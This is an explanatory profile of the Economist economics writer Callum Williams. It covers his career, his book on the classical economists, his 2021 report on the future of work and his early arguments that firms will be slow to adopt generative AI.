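# Callum Williams of The Economist: career, books and writing on AI

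## Who is Callum Williams, and what have they covered at The Economist?

Callum Williams is a British economics journalist and the senior economics writer at The Economist, a London weekly. They joined the newspaper in 2014. They published *The Classical School*, a book on the early economists, in 2020 and a signed report on the future of work in 2021. Since 2023 they have written and spoken about how artificial intelligence is affecting the economy.

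### Education and posts

Williams took an undergraduate degree at Cambridge and a postgraduate degree (an MPhil) at Oxford, and spent 2011-12 at Harvard as a Choate fellow, according to *Callum Williams*, a page by their literary agent, Georgina Capel. Their supervisor at Harvard was Amartya Sen, the Nobel prizewinner known for work on poverty, famine and measuring welfare.

The Harvard year did not lead to a degree. The University of Cambridge's *The Choate Fund* explains that Harvard awards the fellowship to one Cambridge nominee for a single, non-renewable year, and that the fellow enrols as a "non-degree Special Student". Candidates should normally hold a first-class degree or be likely to get one. Those terms suggest that Williams went to Harvard soon after Cambridge and took the Oxford MPhil afterwards, between 2012 and 2014, although the agent's page lists Oxford first. That order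 is an inference, since the biographies date only the Harvard year. They do not name the subject of either degree or mention any research or journalism from before 2014.

Little is recorded about Williams's posts at The Economist. Georgina Capel's page lists them as Britain economics correspondent. The page is undated, but it mentions the book's publication in April 2020, so somebody edited it after that. Hachette Book Group's *Callum Williams*, a publisher's page, gives the present title of senior economics writer and a wider brief of global trends "including the labour market, political economy and housing". The notes to an interview on Pitchfork Economics, a podcast hosted by Nick Hanauer, give the same title and link to an article of April 2021. Most likely, Williams began on Britain and moved to the wider post around 2020 or 2021, and the agent never updated the page. Williams was still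 senior economics writer in early 2025, according to Manifold's *Callum Williams*, the page for another podcast episode, and none of the biographies gives a later title. By then Williams was living in San Francisco and travelling regularly to London.

### Writing without a byline

Williams's journalism is hard to collect because The Economist prints most of its articles without the writer's name. The newspaper explained why in *The Adelphi*, its page about itself, as it stood in June 2018. In the 1840s Wilson wrote almost all of the first few issues, and anonymity let him call himself "we" as if he had a staff. Today it lets many writers speak in one voice. Any member of the editorial staff can attend the weekly debates over the leaders (the editorials), journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. But the main reason is the newspaper's belief that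 what an article says matters more than who wrote it.

There is also a managerial reason for leaving out bylines. Kluth (2008), one of the newspaper's own writers, quotes the former editor Bill Emmott in a blog post, *why the economist has no bylines*. Emmott thought journalists were "egomaniacs" about their own territory, and that working without a byline made them worry about the whole paper instead of their own story.

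The Economist's weekly issue is unsigned, with a few exceptions that matter more than the rule for a biography of Williams. A special report, a set of linked articles on one subject, almost always has a single author, who is named once at the start. Departing editors sign a farewell. Some newsletters also carry names, as do some essays in The World Ahead, an annual preview of the coming year. The Economist identifies its journalists in audio and video, and many of them, including Williams, post on social media under their own names. Anonymity was still the house style in February 2026, when Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* described a publication with "no bylines, one single, unified voice" facing a media market built around individuals. The exceptions may be growing. In April, Dudraj (2026) reported in *'The Economist', which doesn't even reveal the author's name*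 that the newspaper was adding a video feature, Economist Play, to its app.

So an unsigned article counts as Williams's only if a source names them as its writer, and sources often link Williams to an article without doing so. In the Pitchfork Economics interview, for example, Williams used past pandemics and world wars to predict how economies would behave as covid-19 receded. The interview's notes link to an unsigned Economist article of 29 April 2021, "What history tells you about post-pandemic booms". Williams may have written it, but nothing in the notes identifies them as the writer. In a newsroom where colleagues share and rewrite copy, a writer may well go on air to explain an article they only partly wrote.

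Free exchange, the newspaper's weekly column on economic research, is even harder to attribute. Talking Biz News names Ryan Avent as a former writer of the column, but no public source links Williams to a particular instalment. Georgina Capel mentions that Williams also reviews books about music, but no public source identifies any of their reviews by title or date.

### The beats, in Williams's own words

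The BBC World Service, Sky News and Al Jazeera have all interviewed Williams. Williams has also spoken to students at the Harker School about economics and about writing for The Economist, according to Oeconomia's *Callum Williams*. Improve the News' *Callum Williams* quotes their remark of 16 August 2024 that the global economy "actually is not really in danger". The most detailed source by some way is the transcript of the Manifold episode, recorded about a month into Donald Trump's second term as president. The host, Steve Hsu, is a physicist at Michigan State University who also founds technology companies. The conversation includes a long passage on AI and covers most of Williams's beats. Williams said during it that they had written about most of the topics discussed.

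Williams said one of the great successes of rich economies over the previous decade was how easy it had become to find a job. America's unemployment rate was about 4%. Hsu objected that this figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and Williams conceded that American participation in the labour force was low by international standards. They then tested the usual explanations by asking whether each was peculiar to America. They ruled out video games, because other countries have them, and thought competition from Chinese imports was an unlikely cause, because many countries had faced it. Opioids seemed plausible. This test quickly eliminates bad explanations, but it can also eliminate good ones, because a shock that many countries share may still do more damage in one with a thinner safety net.

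Williams had long thought that expensive housing caused San Francisco's street homelessness. After living in the city for some years and reading about the problem, they still thought housing played a part but put more weight on drugs, and on non-profit groups that Williams believes support people in taking drugs. Their main evidence was that the problem had not eased after the city put homeless people into empty hotels during the pandemic. They gave no figures for this, and it falls some way short of the standard of proof they apply elsewhere in the interview.

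The most technical exchange concerned inequality of wealth. Researchers often cannot see what people own, so they work backwards from the income that the assets produce:

wealth = income from assets ÷ rate of return

If the assumed return is 5%, a household that reports $10,000 of such income must own $200,000. Williams objected to using the same rate for everybody. Poorer households tend to keep their money in bank accounts that pay almost nothing, while the rich hold shares and corporate bonds that pay more. If the rich household actually earns 8%, its $10,000 implies only $125,000 of wealth, and the single rate overstates its wealth by more than half. Williams said that after such adjustments, American wealth inequality still follows a U shape, high in the 1920s, lower after the second world war and rising since the 1980s. But the recent rise is much smaller than in the influential work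 of Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman.

Williams doubted that wealth was the right thing to measure, and argued that what matters is how much people can consume. Sweden has a generous welfare state and very unequal wealth, and Williams thought the two were linked because people who expect the state to support them have less reason to save. Williams also distrusted surveys that ask whether people live "paycheck to paycheck", since many American households earning well over $100,000 a year say that they do.

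They applied the same preference when comparing America and Europe. They used actual individual consumption, which adds the value of public services, such as health care and schooling, to what households buy with their own money after tax. On that measure, they said, Europe had roughly kept up with America over the previous 10 to 15 years, even as its GDP per person fell behind. They were gloomier about the future, calling Europe "mostly screwed", though they saw glimmers of hope in Greece, Spain and Portugal. The European Union has removed tariffs on goods but still obstructs trade in services, so a growing firm faces new rules and a new language in each country. Raising large sums of capital is also far easier in America.

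### Brexit and Russia

Much of this rests on a rule that Williams traced to a mistake of their own. In 2016 they, like most of their colleagues, thought Brexit was a very bad idea. After Britain voted for it, they noticed that they wanted the economy to suffer as a punishment and were looking for signs of a collapse, which never came. Their conclusion was "I cannot allow my dislike of that event to influence" the reading of the data, though they admitted that this was very hard in practice.

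Williams applied the rule to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They shared the outrage at the invasion, but thought it had led many analysts to treat every poor Russian statistic as the start of a crash. Forecasters predicted a deep recession, then postponed it to 2023 and again to 2024. In early 2025 journalists were asking whether it would come that year. Later in the conversation, Williams compared these postponements to forecasts that businesses were about to take up AI. Williams said The Economist had broken with the Western consensus by reporting that sanctions would not quickly wreck the Russian economy, and that it had been right. They spoke throughout of what "we" had reported. The agent's page lists Russia and Ukraine among Williams's interests, but the articles belong to the newspaper.

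Their explanation of Russia's resilience starts with substitution. Russians who could no longer easily buy iPhones bought Huawei phones, and Chinese and Indian goods replaced Western ones more generally. Western goods also kept arriving indirectly, as exporters in Germany or Italy sold to buyers in countries such as Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, who sent the goods on to Russia. This raised prices, by about 20% for a Prada handbag or a good bottle of Burgundy in Williams's estimate, but the effect faded as middlemen became more efficient with practice. Russia also found new customers for its oil, with roughly a quarter of it going to India. Williams thought the policy rested on an outdated belief that the American economy was still so dominant that a country shut out of it would be shut out of everything.

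Critics of the newspaper's line said it had relied on misleading official statistics from Russia. Williams replied that the newspaper had analysed the figures itself, taken outside advice, and found them consistent with data from private firms. That is the right kind of check, although Williams did not say in the interview which private data they meant. Critics also said the damage would show in the long run. Williams found this unsatisfying, because no amount of good news in the meantime can disprove a forecast of eventual ruin.

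The claim was about speed, so three years of war are a fair test of it. Williams cited growth of 4.5% in 2024 and unemployment of about 2%, which do not suggest an economy crippled by sanctions. Other parts of their account were less consistent. They mentioned inflation of 2% and soon afterwards called inflation high, so the lower figure presumably belongs to an earlier year. They also said the failure of sanctions had been "pretty obvious" from the start, but described it as becoming clear only gradually, from about the spring of 2022. Three years of resilience also do not show whether sanctions can wear an economy down over ten.

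Williams said that their fairly bullish position on Russia now put them at risk of missing bad news when it came. Two developments worried them. In the autumn of 2024 tighter sanctions had hit Gazprombank, which handles many of the payments for Russia's oil and gas, and the rouble had fallen sharply. Newer measures against oil tankers also seemed to be disrupting exports. The latest data still pointed to growth of 3-4%, against roughly zero in Germany and Britain, but Williams warned that "it could turn".

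## What does The Classical School say about the founders of economics?

People also invoked the founders of economics for support over Brexit. Williams, who covered British politics from the referendum to the policies of Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader until 2020, saw them invoked "in all sorts of doubtful ways", according to the British publisher Profile Books' page for *The Classical School*, his book about those early writers.

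Profile published Williams's *The Classical School: The Turbulent Birth of Economics in Twenty Extraordinary Lives* on 23 April 2020, under licence from The Economist. According to Hachette Book Group's *The Classical School*, PublicAffairs published it in the United States on 19 May as *The Birth of Economics in 20 Enlightened Lives*. The British subtitle suits the book better, since one of the twenty, the banker Richard Cantillon, was a fraudster who may have faked his own murder.

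Each short chapter tells one thinker's life story, explains an idea or two and gives Williams's verdict. Some subjects are famous, including Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus, John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx. Others are much less well known. Bernard Mandeville wrote a poem about a beehive that prospers through its vices. Simonde de Sismondi believed that capitalism would lead to weak growth and recession, and influenced Marx. Dadabhai Naoroji worked out how British rule was impoverishing India.

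Harriet Martineau, another of the less familiar names, wrote popular stories that taught free-market ideas to the British middle class. Williams calls her "the Ayn Rand of Victorian Britain", after the 20th-century novelist who championed capitalism, and ranks her among the most influential economists in the book. Connell (2020), reviewing the book for the Society of Professional Economists, points out that Martineau developed no theories of her own, so Williams evidently counts influence on the public as well as on other economists.

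### Who counts as classical

There is no settled list of classical economists. Marx ended his at Ricardo, who died in 1823. In the 1930s, John Maynard Keynes extended it to almost everyone before himself. Textbooks usually start with Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 and stop about a century later. Williams begins a hundred years before Smith's book, with Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, and continues to Alfred Marshall, who died in 1924.

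Williams identifies classical economists mainly by their method, according to Silvester's (2020) review for the magazine Spear's, *A 'pithy' guide to history's most influential economists*. Unlike modern economists, they set out their theories without mathematics, and they tended to ask similar philosophical questions.

That fits Smith and Mill well, but not everyone in the book. Williams credits François Quesnay, a Frenchman who charted how one group's spending becomes another's income, with the "first attempt to view the economy as a scientific, mathematical system". William Stanley Jevons set out to make economics mathematical, and Marshall had trained as a mathematician. Historians usually count Jevons among those who ended the classical school, so the last chapters make more sense as an account of how it ended than as portraits of its members.

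The twenty disagreed about a great deal. Colbert, a mercantilist, believed that a country prospers by exporting more than it imports, because the surplus brings in gold and silver. In the following century Hume, the Scottish philosopher, argued that the surplus would not last. More money in a country pushes up prices there, so exports fall and imports rise. The surplus then shrinks and the gold flows out again. Economists call this the price-specie-flow mechanism. Williams thinks Hume deserves more credit as an economist, and blames his "undeserved obscurity" on the fame of his best friend, Smith.

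The founders also disagreed about whether weak demand could cause recessions. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French businessman who had spied on British industry, argued that producing goods generates the income to buy other goods. Williams considers Say's law "misunderstood by almost everyone who has ever talked about it". People usually summarise it as "supply creates its own demand", which suggests that whatever a firm makes will sell. Williams prefers a subtler version, in which a lack of demand should not cause recessions. Malthus and Sismondi thought demand could fall short across a whole economy, and Keynes later took Malthus's side.

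These writers were also describing economies very unlike modern ones. Around the year 1000, Iran and Iraq were the richest countries for which figures exist, but they were only about 50% richer than the poorest, which included Britain. By 1900 Britain was more than eight times as rich as China. A reader, Fraser Kinnear, posted these figures from *The Classical School* in a Goodreads review. Williams uses this sort of background to explain ideas that now look odd. Hume was terrified of public debt, for example, but he wrote when the British government was only beginning to look like a reliable borrower.

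In the conclusion, Williams gives three reasons to study the history of economic thought: people often misrepresent these thinkers; events shaped their ideas, so the ideas help to explain the events; and modern economists are just as fallible, despite their formulae. Williams admits to being "frequently baffled at the short-sightedness and daftness" of some of what they read.

### Smith's invisible hand

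Williams says that Smith used the image of the "invisible hand" only three times in all his writing, and in a different way each time. He is objecting to the common belief that it was Smith's name for the market, which turns private selfishness into public good.

In an essay on the history of astronomy, Smith wrote that ancient peoples credited the gods with thunder and lightning but did not think "the invisible hand of Jupiter" made fire burn. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), rich landlords cannot eat everything their land produces, so an invisible hand leads them to share it with their workers. In *The Wealth of Nations*, merchants prefer to invest at home because it feels safer, and an invisible hand leads them to raise the country's output without meaning to.

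Williams is right that this does not amount to a theory of markets. But Kinnear's notes report a stronger claim, that none of the three passages illustrates the benevolence of market forces, and that goes too far. Smith wrote that a merchant who pursues his own gain often serves society "more effectually than when he really intends to promote it". This is close to the popular belief, except that Smith said it happens often, not always, and, as Connell observes, he never made clear that the hand leads to the best outcome.

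Williams suspects that Smith took the image of the invisible hand from *Macbeth*, in which Macbeth calls on the night and its "bloody and invisible hand" shortly before Banquo's murder. Scholars have offered other interpretations. Denis, in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, takes the hand to be God's and finds "a profoundly medieval outlook" in Smith's work.

Williams complains more broadly that people read *The Wealth of Nations* without *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He argues that the two books together show that Smith thought people "inherently social" rather than inherently selfish. They also contradict Smith's progressive admirers, some of whom wrongly deny that he really favoured the division of labour.

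Admirers of small government like to quote Smith as saying that a country needs little more than peace, easy taxes and tolerable justice to grow rich. According to Kinnear, Williams says that Smith never wrote the line and that his biographer, Dugald Stewart, attributed it to him. That claim needs correcting, because Stewart said he was quoting a paper Smith had written in 1755. The paper is lost, so nobody can confirm the wording, but that is a weaker objection than saying Smith never wrote the line.

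Williams finds Smith "not quite the trailblazer he is commonly portrayed as", and says he had a gift for phrases but wrote some impenetrable prose. Williams is hardest on Smith's labour theory of value, the idea that the labour needed to make a good determines what it is worth. In Smith's example of a nation of hunters, if killing a beaver takes twice as much work as killing a deer, one beaver should trade for two deer. Williams thinks this theory sent economists from Ricardo to Marx in the wrong direction, and that Say was better in arguing that a thing is worth what people will pay for it.

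The charge is a little harsh on Smith. He confined the rule to primitive societies, and said that once people own land and capital, prices must cover rent and profit as well as wages. Ricardo applied the rule to a modern economy, though he too added qualifications.

### Malthus on famine

Hachette Book Group lists the belief that Malthus thought famines desirable among the myths that the book takes on. Malthus's argument, first published in 1798, starts from two rates of growth. If nothing held it back, population would double every 25 years. Food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each period:

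population: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 ...

food: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 ...

After 225 years, or nine doublings, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. Malthus did not expect this to happen, because people without food die. Either people would marry later and have fewer children, or hunger, disease and war would hold the population down.

Famine was part of Malthus's theory, but he did not welcome it, calling it "the last, the most dreadful resource of nature". His reputation for cruelty comes partly from his opposition to poor relief, which he thought would encourage births and spread the misery. It also comes from a passage in later editions that proposes narrower streets, more crowded houses and the return of the plague. He meant the passage ironically, to show readers who would not encourage late marriage what they were choosing instead.

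Williams thinks Malthus was wrong about population because he failed to see that productivity could grow faster than the number of people. This is a fair criticism of Malthus's forecast, but less fair to him as an observer of earlier centuries, when population growth often did push wages down. Williams credits him with another major idea, that an economy can suffer from too little demand, and concludes that Malthus owed his influence to good ideas as well as bad ones.

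The book also has a chapter on the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and one of the people Malthus was arguing with. Condorcet believed that people in a famine should receive money instead of food, an idea close to the later work of Amartya Sen, who had supervised Williams at Harvard.

### Naoroji and the drain from India

Naoroji is little known rather than misquoted. According to Daunton's *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* (2023), he came to England in 1855 as a cotton trader and professor of Gujarati, and in 1892 became the first Indian to enter the House of Commons, as the Liberal member for Central Finsbury. He founded the East Indian Association in 1866 with money from Indian princes. It pressed for Indians to be able to join the civil service that governed them, and publicised his theory of the "drain".

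In *Vernacular Liberalism, Capitalism, and Anti-Imperialism in the Political Thought of Dadabhai Naoroji*, Visana says Naoroji's theory explains how a colonial government could take a dependent country's wealth and leave it poor. India sold more abroad than it bought. An independent country in that position would accumulate gold or claims on foreigners. But much of India's surplus went to Britain to pay officials' salaries and pensions and interest on debt, so India got nothing back for it. Naoroji used the export surplus to measure India's loss, whereas Colbert would have seen it as a sign of success.

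Williams argues that Naoroji was the first person "to think systematically about the economic impact of colonialism". Smith devoted a long chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* to colonies more than a century before Naoroji entered Parliament, but he wrote mostly about European settlers and about what the colonies cost Britain. Williams's claim is therefore much stronger if it refers to the effect on the people Europeans ruled.

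Silvester remarks that Naoroji may seem out of place in the book because he had so little influence on other economists. He did have a theory, though, unlike Martineau, who had plenty of influence without one. Williams includes both, which makes the book more interesting but its definition of the classical school rather loose.

### Reviews and objections

Professional reviewers liked the book. Silvester found it "pithy and amusing" and enjoyed its irreverence, and Connell called it "fascinating" and "very well written". Neither raised a serious objection. Philip Aldrick praises the clear style and the "well-lived lives and grisly endings" in the excerpts from his Times review that Profile Books reprints, though a publisher is unlikely to reprint complaints. Almost three-quarters of the book's 197 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars.

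The useful criticism comes from ordinary readers, several of whom wanted more depth. One would have preferred five economists to twenty, which is reasonable, since the book's 226 pages leave only about 11 for each. Angie Boyter loved the history but often had to look up economic terms that Williams used before explaining them. She also lost track of the characters, partly because Williams names sources in the text rather than in the notes.

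Stefan Bruun, who gave the book two stars, thought it relied too heavily on other historians and counted 13 quotations from one of them, Joseph Schumpeter. That is about one every 17 pages, which is hardly excessive given that Schumpeter wrote one of the standard histories of the subject. Bruun's stronger complaint is that the book should have distinguished more clearly between what the economists thought and how later writers interpreted them. That distinction is especially important in a book meant to correct misreadings.

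The most serious objection concerns Marx. A reader called Kirk admired the rest of the book but thought the chapters on Marx, Friedrich Engels and Rosa Luxemburg "wildly inaccurate" and full of sneers. Haziq Hakimi also found Williams unfair to Marx, though he enjoyed the other two chapters. A third reader saw The Economist's liberal outlook in much of the analysis. Williams is certainly warmer about Mill, who wanted strict limits on inheritance and a share of land and capital for workers. Williams writes that socialist thought has gone from Mill, "via a massive Marxist-Leninist detour", back to him.

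Kirk gives no examples of the errors, but Connell's summary of the Marx chapter contains two claims that look doubtful. One is that Marx did not believe in empirical evidence, though long stretches of *Capital* rely on factory inspectors' reports and parliamentary papers. The other is that Marx later realised that the labour theory of value did not hold. In the third volume he accepted that goods do not generally sell in proportion to the labour that goes into them, but he tried to reconcile this with his theory, which he never gave up. Many economists think this attempt failed. If Connell's summary is accurate, Williams took less care over Marx's writing than over Smith's.

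## What did Williams say about automation and jobs before ChatGPT?

In April 2021, a year after *The Classical School* came out, The Economist published *The future of work*, an eight-chapter special report under Williams's name. Williams applied the history of economic thought to the current debate about jobs, pointing out that people have complained about work since the dawn of capitalism. Adam Smith worried that industry would make workmen stupid, and by the end of the 1960s Americans were talking of "blue-collar blues". Just before covid-19, the usual complaint was that jobs were insecure, badly paid and pointless, and that robots would soon take them anyway. Williams thought most of this was wrong, and expected work to be better after the pandemic than before it.

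### The labour market before and during covid-19

Williams's evidence comes from the 37 countries then in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. *A bright future for the world of work* reported that unemployment in rich countries stood in 2019 at its lowest level since the 1960s, and that more than half of them had a record share of working-age people in jobs. Pay was growing by nearly 3% a year, and the wages of the worst-paid Americans were rising 50% faster than those of the best-paid. Britain had fewer low-paid jobs than at any time since 1977. Two economists at the London School of Economics, Alan Manning and Graham Mazeine, looked for a rise in job insecurity in America, Britain and Germany and found no trend.

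These figures contradict the claim that work was getting steadily worse. But 2019 followed a decade of growth, when almost any labour market looks good, and Williams conceded that income inequality was still high by historical standards.

The pandemic then destroyed jobs quickly. Unemployment across the rich world rose from 5% to 9% in April 2020, and in America from 4% to nearly 15% in a month. In June the OECD forecast that a second wave of infections would raise its members' unemployment rate to 12.6%. The second wave came, and a third in some countries, but the rate had fallen to 6.9% by the end of the year, as Williams reported in *Labour markets are working, but also changing* (2021).

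Official unemployment figures made the recovery look stronger than it was, and Williams tried to correct them. Counting everyone who had left the labour force as unemployed raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points. Furlough schemes also kept people on the payroll who were doing no work. To allow for this, the newspaper adapted a method from UBS, a bank, for estimating unemployment from total hours worked. On that measure Europe's rate rose from 7% in 2019 to 20% in the second quarter of 2020, then fell to 10% in the third.

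Williams attributes this to the unusual nature of the recession. Unemployment normally rises about 50% faster than it falls, because a worker can lose a job in minutes but needs much longer to find another. But in the spring of 2020 most unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff, and a large majority of those who left unemployment in May and June went back to their old employers. Others found work in warehouses and delivery. In 2020 Americans also founded 1.5m businesses likely to employ people, 16% more than the year before.

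### Who lost most

Low-paid workers had benefited little from the recovery. In January 2021 America had over 25% fewer jobs paying less than $27,000 a year than 12 months earlier, even as better-paid jobs came back. In Europe unemployment among people with degrees was only slightly higher than before the pandemic, but among those who had dropped out of school it had risen much more.

Many low-paid people who kept their jobs had to risk infection to do them. In *The biggest losers from covid-19* (2021), Williams wrote about "essential" workers, who supply food, heating, transport and health care and mostly cannot work from home. In Britain they earned 8% less than other employees on average. Deaths among Californians of working age rose by 22% between March and October 2020, but by 50% among bakers and 60% among line cooks. Such comparisons cannot separate the effects of a job from those of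 crowded housing or poor health, and Williams said only that the workplaces "probably" killed people. Williams also thought these workers had too little power to protect themselves. An English courier described riders without protective equipment and colleagues who lost their jobs after complaining about customers who broke covid rules.

### What would change

Williams expected home working to last and to improve office jobs, partly by forcing managers to communicate better. Americans had spent 5% of their working time at home before the pandemic and 60% in the spring of 2020. In a survey that he cites in *The rise of working from home*, employees now wanted to spend nearly half their working time at home, while employers expected about a fifth. But he thought the gains would go mainly to the well-educated, and he feared the politics of a society in which they met other workers only when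 opening the door for a delivery.

Policy was also moving in workers' favour. In *Changing central banks—and governments* (2021), Williams wrote that policymakers had come to see how much a booming economy helps the poor. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was now willing to let inflation exceed 2% for a time if that brought more people into work. Williams wanted governments to go further. The proposals in *Pessimism about the labour market is overdone* (2021) include Danish-style welfare, which combines generous benefits with incentives to take a job, and tougher fines for companies that pass off employees as contractors. Williams doubted that trade unions would revive.

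### The chapter on robots

Williams's chapter on automation, *Robots threaten jobs less than fearmongers claim* (2021), begins at a café in Toronto with a robot barista. When he visited, a group of people stood around trying to make the robot work.

Economists had good reasons to expect more such machines. In a recession a firm's revenue falls but its wages usually do not, so workers become more expensive relative to machines. Joel Blit of the University of Waterloo found that all of Canada's losses of routine jobs had come in the past three recessions. A pandemic gives firms another reason to automate, because robots do not catch or spread disease. Earlier outbreaks of H1N1 and Ebola had hastened their adoption. Firms were telling consultants about ambitious plans to automate, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Congress that employers already seemed to be replacing workers with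 machines.

Williams looked for signs of this and found few. American imports of industrial robots fell by 3% in 2020, and sales at Rockwell Automation, the largest company devoted to industrial automation, fell by 5.5%. Williams distrusted the consultants' surveys because a manager is unlikely to tell McKinsey that she has no interest in new technology. The import figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because total American imports fell by more than 3% that year, so robots may have made up a growing share of purchases.

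Williams's main test used a method from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that divides jobs into routine ones, with repetitive patterns that a machine can learn, and non-routine ones. The routine share of American employment had been shrinking since the 1980s. Faster automation should have made it shrink faster, but the decline slowed, and America had at least 900,000 more routine jobs than the old trend implied. The Economist repeated the test in an unsigned article later in 2021 and found that routine jobs made up 41.4% of employment in May, compared with an expected 40.9%.

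But the share of routine jobs can also rise because other jobs disappear. Lockdowns hit restaurants and hotels hardest, and economists usually class waiting at tables and cleaning rooms as non-routine work. Losing those jobs would push up the routine share even if machines were replacing clerks as quickly as ever. Williams saw the same kind of problem in research from the Philadelphia Fed, which found that the pandemic had displaced more workers in automatable occupations. Taxi drivers, for instance, lost work because people travelled less, not because self-driving cars replaced them.

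Williams gave a better example in the Pitchfork Economics interview a few months later. Australia, which had beaten the virus for the time being, had as many people doing manual data entry as before. This comparison uses the number of people, not their share of all workers, so the collapse of other jobs cannot explain the result. Williams called predictions of a robot takeover "a bit of a bugbear" and complained that very few people making such predictions bother to check whether it is happening. Williams's own answer was "not yet, but that might change".

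Their other evidence was the poor record of past forecasts. *Time* magazine wrote of "the automation jobless" in 1961, at the start of a decade of low unemployment. Williams also said that people had misread a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford as meaning that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Frey and Osborne did write that, but the mistake was to treat it as a forecast that the jobs would disappear. Two OECD researchers had since found that countries at greater risk in 2012 later had stronger employment growth. Williams added that Japan, Singapore and South Korea combine many robots with low unemployment, though a country short of workers also has more reason to buy robots.

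Williams blamed the failed forecasts partly on the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. A machine that lowers the cost of one thing leaves customers with money to spend on another, so a country may need fewer checkout attendants but more massage therapists. Daniel Susskind, also of Oxford, replies that people need not be the ones who do the new work. Someone who saves money on robot coffee may spend it on a massage from a robot, and a French company had already built one.

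Much of Williams's answer concerned only the pandemic. He said that automating a business requires people to study how it operates, which is hard by video call, and that firms avoid big investments when the future is uncertain. The point about investment was out of date within months. By the time of the Pitchfork interview, he was describing a "once-in-a-generation investment boom", with computer sales "going completely nuts".

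Their more lasting argument was that customers often pay for the person as well as the work. Patients and pupils want sympathy from a human. Machine-made coffee does better than human-made coffee in blind tastings, yet drinkers are annoyed to learn that they have paid for it. A man in Japan was charging the equivalent of $95 to keep people company while doing nothing in particular. This is a good reply to Susskind about nurses and teachers, but it doesn't apply to clerks who never meet customers.

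### The year of the worker

Williams extended the report's optimism to a forecast for 2022 in *Why 2022 will be the year of the worker* (2021), a signed essay for The World Ahead 2022. Williams expected workers to benefit from home working, the absence of job-killing robots, and policymakers who cared more about unemployment than inflation. Williams wrote that workers already had more bargaining power than they had enjoyed for years, with Americans resigning in near-record numbers and employers across the rich world unable to fill 30m vacancies. Williams noted that too much worker power can cause inflation, but saw no need to worry.

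They were right about jobs. The OECD's *Unemployment rates updated September 2026* (2026) shows that OECD unemployment reached a historic low of 4.8% in June 2023 and was still only 4.9% in July 2026. America's rate was 4.0% in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

They were much less right about bargaining power. Prices soon rose faster than pay, and in 2023 the OECD reported that real wages were falling in nearly all its member countries, according to HRreview. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, concluded at the end of 2022 that it had not been the workers' year after all. Her column, also published in The Irish Times as *Has the advantage really swung from capital to labour* (2022), helps to explain why so many vacancies did so little for pay. In the late 1970s about 60% of American workers under collective agreements had a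 clause that raised their wages with prices, but by the 1990s the figure was 20%. In the euro zone only about 3% of private-sector employees have such automatic protection. Altunbuken, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) had already warned in *Power plays* that very tight labour markets are rare, and that British workers could not rely on one for lasting growth in real wages.

Williams was right about jobs and wrong about pay, and the two are connected. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) lists low real wages, held down by inflation, among the likely reasons employment stayed so strong, because they made workers cheaper to employ. By early 2026 real wages were growing again in virtually all OECD countries, but in a third of them they were still below their early 2021 level. The lowest-paid did better than most, because the minimum wage rose faster than prices in virtually every country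 that has one.

Williams's main mistake was trusting central banks to keep monetary policy loose. The essay cites a promise by Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, to keep stimulating the economy until employment rose substantially. Four months later the Fed began raising interest rates, and by the summer of 2023 they were above 5%. *Riding high in a workers’ world*, the unsigned Economist leader that accompanied the special report, predicted a "golden age" for labour but warned that it would be a disaster if central banks lost their credibility on inflation. Unemployment stayed low even after rates went up, so Williams's forecast for jobs depended less on support from policy than he and The Economist had supposed.

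Williams's forecast for home working was close. It had the share of working time spent away from the office settling at roughly five times its old level, or about 25% for Americans. Firms expected the same, Williams reported in a second signed essay, *The fight over the hybrid future of work* (2021). Since 2022, surveys have put the American figure at a little over a quarter of paid working days, far below the half that employees said they wanted.

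Williams probably underestimated the pandemic's effect on automation in forecasting a "modest impact", since factories around the world installed record numbers of robots in 2021 and again in 2022. But Williams was right about the more important part of the forecast, that the mass unemployment others feared would not follow.

### Robots, software and generative AI

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made generative AI famous, Williams was writing about robot baristas, baggage machines, driverless taxis and software that handles repetitive tasks. He mentioned machines that read medical scans or compose music in the style of Bach as examples of technology "intruding into new territory", but had no way to measure how they might affect employment. The test of routine jobs cannot measure this either, because it treats writing, programming and analysis as hard to automate. By March 2023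 The Economist was reporting on AI assistants for sales staff and other office workers in an unsigned article, *Where are all the robots?*

Low unemployment since 2021 supports what Williams said about robots, but it doesn't show that the same claims would have been right about chatbots. The lump-of-labour argument applies to any technology, and so does Susskind's reply to it. The argument about human contact is harder to extend to office work, because a patient may insist on a human nurse but few people care who drafted a letter from their insurer.

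## What has Williams argued about AI and the economy since 2023?

Williams's main argument about generative AI is that companies will adopt it more slowly than most people expect. Williams and a colleague, Arjun Ramani, made this argument in *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence*, which The Economist published online on 16 July 2023 and printed in the 22 July issue as "Machine dreams". The article has no byline, but Ramani names Williams as co-author in a newsletter extract from that week, which a blogger called The Reductionist reposted in *AI Vey (Shared as a Public Service.)*. The extract does not give the article's title, but it makes the same argument and cites the same survey of small firms.

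### The article with Ramani

The article begins with the tractor. In 1920 only 4% of American farms had one, and even in the 1950s fewer than half did. An invention does little for an economy until it spreads to ordinary firms, a process economists call diffusion.

Williams and Ramani compare Japan and France to show how much diffusion matters. Japan produces more patents per person than any country except South Korea, but new technology spreads poorly there. In the late 2010s only 47% of its large firms managed their supply chains by computer, against 95% in New Zealand. The newspaper calculated that Japan was about 40% poorer than expected from its record of innovation. France invents less but copies well, and the productivity gap between its top and middling firms is less than half of Britain's.

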